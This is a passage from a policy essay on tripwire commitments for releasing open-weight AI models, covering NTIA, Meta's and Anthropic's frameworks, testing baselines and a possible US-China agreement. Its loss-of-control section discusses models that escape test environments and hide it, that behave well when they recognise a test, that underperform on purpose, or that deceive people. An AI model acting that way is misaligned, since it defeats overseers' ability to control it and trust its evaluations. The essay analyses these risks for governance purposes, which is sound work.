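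The buffer has to allow for tools that do not exist yet, because testers cannot try them. A closed model can have a narrow buffer, because its developer can repeat the test whenever it adds a tool and restrict access if the score gets too high. The developer of an open model has to allow in advance for every improvement users might make later. If new tools could add 25 points, that developer should publish only models that score below 25 after hostile fine-tuning.

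A limit of 25 would also hold back models that would never have reached 50, so the wide buffer that open release needs is the part of the compromise a sceptic has most reason to reject.

### What governments and companies have done

The American government came close to adopting an if-then approach in July 2024. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* after a public consultation that drew 332 comments. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government choose indicators for each serious risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and decide in advance which responses to consider when an indicator reaches its threshold. The responses ranged from controls on dangerous materials to a ban on publishing certain weights.

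NTIA also wanted the government to keep measuring what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability's appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one. Restrictions on open models work best during that time, because nobody can remove an ability from every open model once it has spread. Raschka's 93-day lag is one estimate of this runway. President Biden ordered the NTIA study in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

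Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, accepted the general idea of a tripwire in 2024 without saying where it should be. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April that Meta would stop publishing its models if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and publishing no longer seemed responsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract and that what mattered was whether Meta could limit the harm.

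Patel then described a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change, and pointed out that users could remove any safeguard by fine-tuning. Zuckerberg agreed that this was a problem but replied that AI in too few hands could be as dangerous as AI available to everyone. By July 2025 he was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as it approached superintelligence, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025).

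Meta had by then put some tripwires in writing. In its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the danger. According to Techzine, Meta would also not release a high-risk model until safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level. The dangers listed in the framework included people with little or moderate skill obtaining known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical commentary, quotes this list but objects that the thresholds for cyberattacks seem very high and the safeguards unpromising.

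The framework did not commit Meta to publishing its test results. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had recently released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own thresholds, so outsiders could not tell how close those models had come to a tripwire.

Moonshot used a different safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Removing data has an important advantage for open models, because the protection is in the weights and so comes with every copy.

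Karnofsky points out several difficulties with removing dangerous material from training data. Developers may not find all of it, and a model trained without it may be worse at ordinary chemistry or biology. They also have to remove everything before training starts, since retraining to take out something they missed would be very expensive. Methods for making a trained model forget material were not well established when he wrote in 2024. Attackers may be able to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, so developers should test for that too.

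Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81 per cent on the hacking test after the removal. Under an if-then commitment, a safeguard has to bring the model below the tripwire. In the worked example, removing data from Model C would achieve little if its score fell only from 60 to 52.

antirez, who defends openness, points to data removal as a protection that developers can use once AI becomes dangerous enough in fields like biology. He presents it as an option and not as a condition for publishing a model, so it falls short of an if-then commitment.

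In his July 2026 statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in hacking, biology and alignment. He welcomed recent industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. But he did not say in that statement what result would count as failing, or what would happen to a model that failed. Advocates of openness have good reason to ask for both answers in advance, because a test without a published threshold for failure could be used to block any open model.

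### Disputed baselines and inconclusive tests

People need to agree on what to compare a model with before they can decide whether it has crossed a tripwire. Anthropic's early policy measured added risk against what people could do with search engines and textbooks at the time. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" allows a much more lenient comparison. If a rival's model can already help with an attack, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, however dangerous both models are. Meta changed the phrase to "substantially contribute" in its 2026 successor to the framework, and a model can do that even when others offer the same help.

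A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, prevents developers from justifying each release by pointing to the last one. But it can also lead them to withhold a model when an equally dangerous one is already public, which denies ordinary users the model's benefits and does little to stop attackers. A sensible rule would have developers use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, then consider separately whether withholding it would still do any good.

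Tests can also be wrong. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, or pass because it had memorised similar questions. Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never completely rule out a tripwire capability. Bateman and colleagues report a deeper disagreement among experts, some of whom hope that better tests will show how close a model is to the danger zone, while others expect people to keep disputing where the zone begins.

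Anthropic's experience shows how long the uncertainty can last. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model added little risk. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone", where a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single clear line.

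An if-then rule for open weights therefore has to specify who must prove what. A model in the grey zone stays closed if developers have to show that it is safe, but the developer can publish it if the government has to show that it is dangerous. Nine months is about three times the 93-day lag, so open models could reach the grey zone before anyone understands the closed models that got there first.

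### Developers in other countries

A company that keeps its commitment may fall behind one that never made any. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Such a clause makes a commitment easier to sign, but the commitment may then lapse when competition is most intense.

Zuckerberg drew a different conclusion in August 2026, when Meta published the open model Muse Glimmer. The company also promised to publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In an essay quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that restricting foreign open models would not work and that America should remove obstacles to its own. If American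 tripwires apply only to American developers, he can reasonably count them among those obstacles.

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, who study AI governance, are more hopeful about an agreement with China. They argued in The Wire China in 2026 that open models are a promising subject for such an agreement because researchers in any country can inspect published weights and check whether they meet a standard, so neither government would have to trust the other's inspectors. Both governments also want open models to succeed and would suffer from a public backlash after a serious incident. Loke and Casper propose that experts from both countries meet regularly, agree on standards for high-risk open models, and eventually discuss limits on capabilities.

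There is already some basis for such commitments. In 2025 China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and an American government centre has tested models from DeepSeek. But outsiders can test open weights only after publication, when a failed test comes too late to stop the release. For a tripwire to work, Moonshot or Meta would have to give testers the weights beforehand, which again requires trust.

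### Tripwires for loss of control

Five of the six candidate tripwires in Karnofsky's sketch concern things people might do with AI. They include advising amateurs on weapons, helping state weapons programmes, making persuasion much cheaper, and finding new software flaws much faster. The sixth is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. It is the most relevant to loss of control, because systems that improve AI largely by themselves could become more capable before people had time to check them.

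Even for this tripwire, developers would not know which safeguard to use. Karnofsky says a developer would need a strong plan to prevent, detect or counter an AI that seeks power against its developer's wishes, but that the science of doing so is young. The group at Bellagio likewise found thresholds for autonomy "quite undertheorized". By contrast, the goal of stopping a model from giving weapons advice is clear, even if it is hard to achieve.

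Developers have since begun to fill this gap. Meta added a section on loss of control to its 2026 framework. The breach of Hugging Face suggests a more concrete tripwire, namely a model that escapes from an isolated test environment and tries to hide what it did. For an open release, testers would have to examine the model without the monitoring and instructions that a company normally puts around it. Those safeguards made break-ins much rarer in OpenAI's tests, but they are not part of the weights.

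A model that is good at deception might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. A good result would then be weak evidence of safety, and it would get weaker as models improved. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of whether it can design a weapon, but testers can at least train it to do its best and see how it then performs.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a further doubt by listing tripwires that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as signs that a model deceives people or only pretends to share their aims. The post argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should pause, as they would have promised to. Someone who writes a list in hindsight can choose tripwires that models have already crossed, and a lie in an artificial experiment is much less serious than one that helps a model escape.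 Still, the example shows how easily people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. A useful tripwire has to be specific enough that nobody can redefine it when a model reaches it.

### Promises that companies withdraw

In September 2023 Anthropic made one of the firmest promises of this kind. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this approach. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of its own safety goals, and reports on its models' risks.

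Karnofsky led the work on the new policy and defends it. He thinks some competitors would see one company's pause as an opportunity, and he expects no leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He also believes the old promise put pressure on Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher tripwires would have forced the company to stop or slow its work at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

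This is a serious problem for any commitment in which developers judge their own models. Outside testers would help, as would a law applying the same tripwire to every competitor. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises would not keep companies from racing towards large profits, and that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. GovAI credits the companies' policies with providing a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But Karnofsky sees little sign of laws that would require a pause, and the current federal bills that could block a release have not passed.

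Karnofsky believes the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Much of this protection comes from separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. An open developer could not keep the same promise this way.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence against a promise that covers only the publication of weights. A company that pauses development falls behind its competitors, while a company that withholds weights can still sell access to the model and train the next one. Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026, which *Life After Llama* connects with Meta's wish to compete for business customers. If companies withhold weights for commercial reasons, they can do so for safety as well. Withholding them would be harder for a company that relies on free downloads to win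 users.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander recommends a different approach to misuse. He would campaign for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly after one, and cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face incident. In his view, people who ask for restrictions too early use up political goodwill and probably still lose.

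He does not think this is true of hacking. If criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to ban such models long before the internet collapses. He expects a similar response to the first AI-assisted anthrax attack, even if it kills only two people. He admits that accepting such losses sounds callous, but he thinks advocates of openness have a point about freedom from large companies. He also thinks they deserve a chance to show that good AI can protect people from bad AI, although he would be shocked if they succeeded.

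Alexander's approach avoids some of the difficulties with tripwires. A real attack would persuade many people whom a test score would not, and nobody would have to give up a harmless model because of an uncertain forecast. The approach also fits the July 2026 letter's preference for acting on demonstrated harms.

But a ban after an attack would apply only to future releases. If the attack came six months after a model's publication and the government needed three more months to act, every dangerous model published in those nine months would remain available. The approach also depends on the first disaster being small. Alexander thinks it will be, partly because he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would provide warnings.

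A frightened government might also ban far more than it needed to. Advocates of openness therefore have their own reason to prefer a rule agreed in advance that could restrict only the few most dangerous models. A law could also combine the two approaches. For example, it could require staged release for every model that scores above 35 once an attack with an open model has caused a certain amount of damage, and block publication at a score of 50 even without an attack.

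Alexander makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI. Early tripwires matter most for this danger, but nobody has yet written good ones for it.

### What would change LeCun's mind?

An if-then commitment requires sceptics to say what evidence would change their policy. LeCun told TIME in 2024 that future systems would be "a different story", but he did not name an ability that would make him oppose publishing one. He later conceded that models can invent a little in coding and mathematics but still supported open release, so that ability was evidently not a tripwire for him.

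Most of his allies have been no more specific. The signatories of the July letter referred to demonstrated harms rather than abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course, but did not say which capability should prompt it. Lambert worries about opening a model that is alone at the frontier, but that condition depends on the model's lead over others rather than on what it can do. Zuckerberg avoided Patel's question in 2024, but Meta answered part of it in its framework the following year. LeCun was still the company's chief AI scientist then, though that does not show he agreed with the framework.

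LeCun's own arguments could supply the missing tripwires. He says a chatbot cannot provide the practical skill that a biological weapon requires. Hong and colleagues tested a similar claim in 2025 and found no clear sign that AI helped beginners complete the core laboratory tasks. A government could repeat the trial with newer models and set the tripwire at a completion rate of 15 per cent with AI, as long as the rate without AI stayed near 5 per cent. It would need about 140 people in each group, nearly twice as many as in 2025, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If LeCun is right, open models would stay below the tripwire, and the only loss would be the cost of the trials.

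LeCun could make a similar offer on loss of control. He blames the recent escapes on badly designed test environments. Security engineers he trusts could build one they consider sound, and developers could test their models in it before publishing the weights. If a model escaped from that environment too, bad design would no longer be a convincing explanation.
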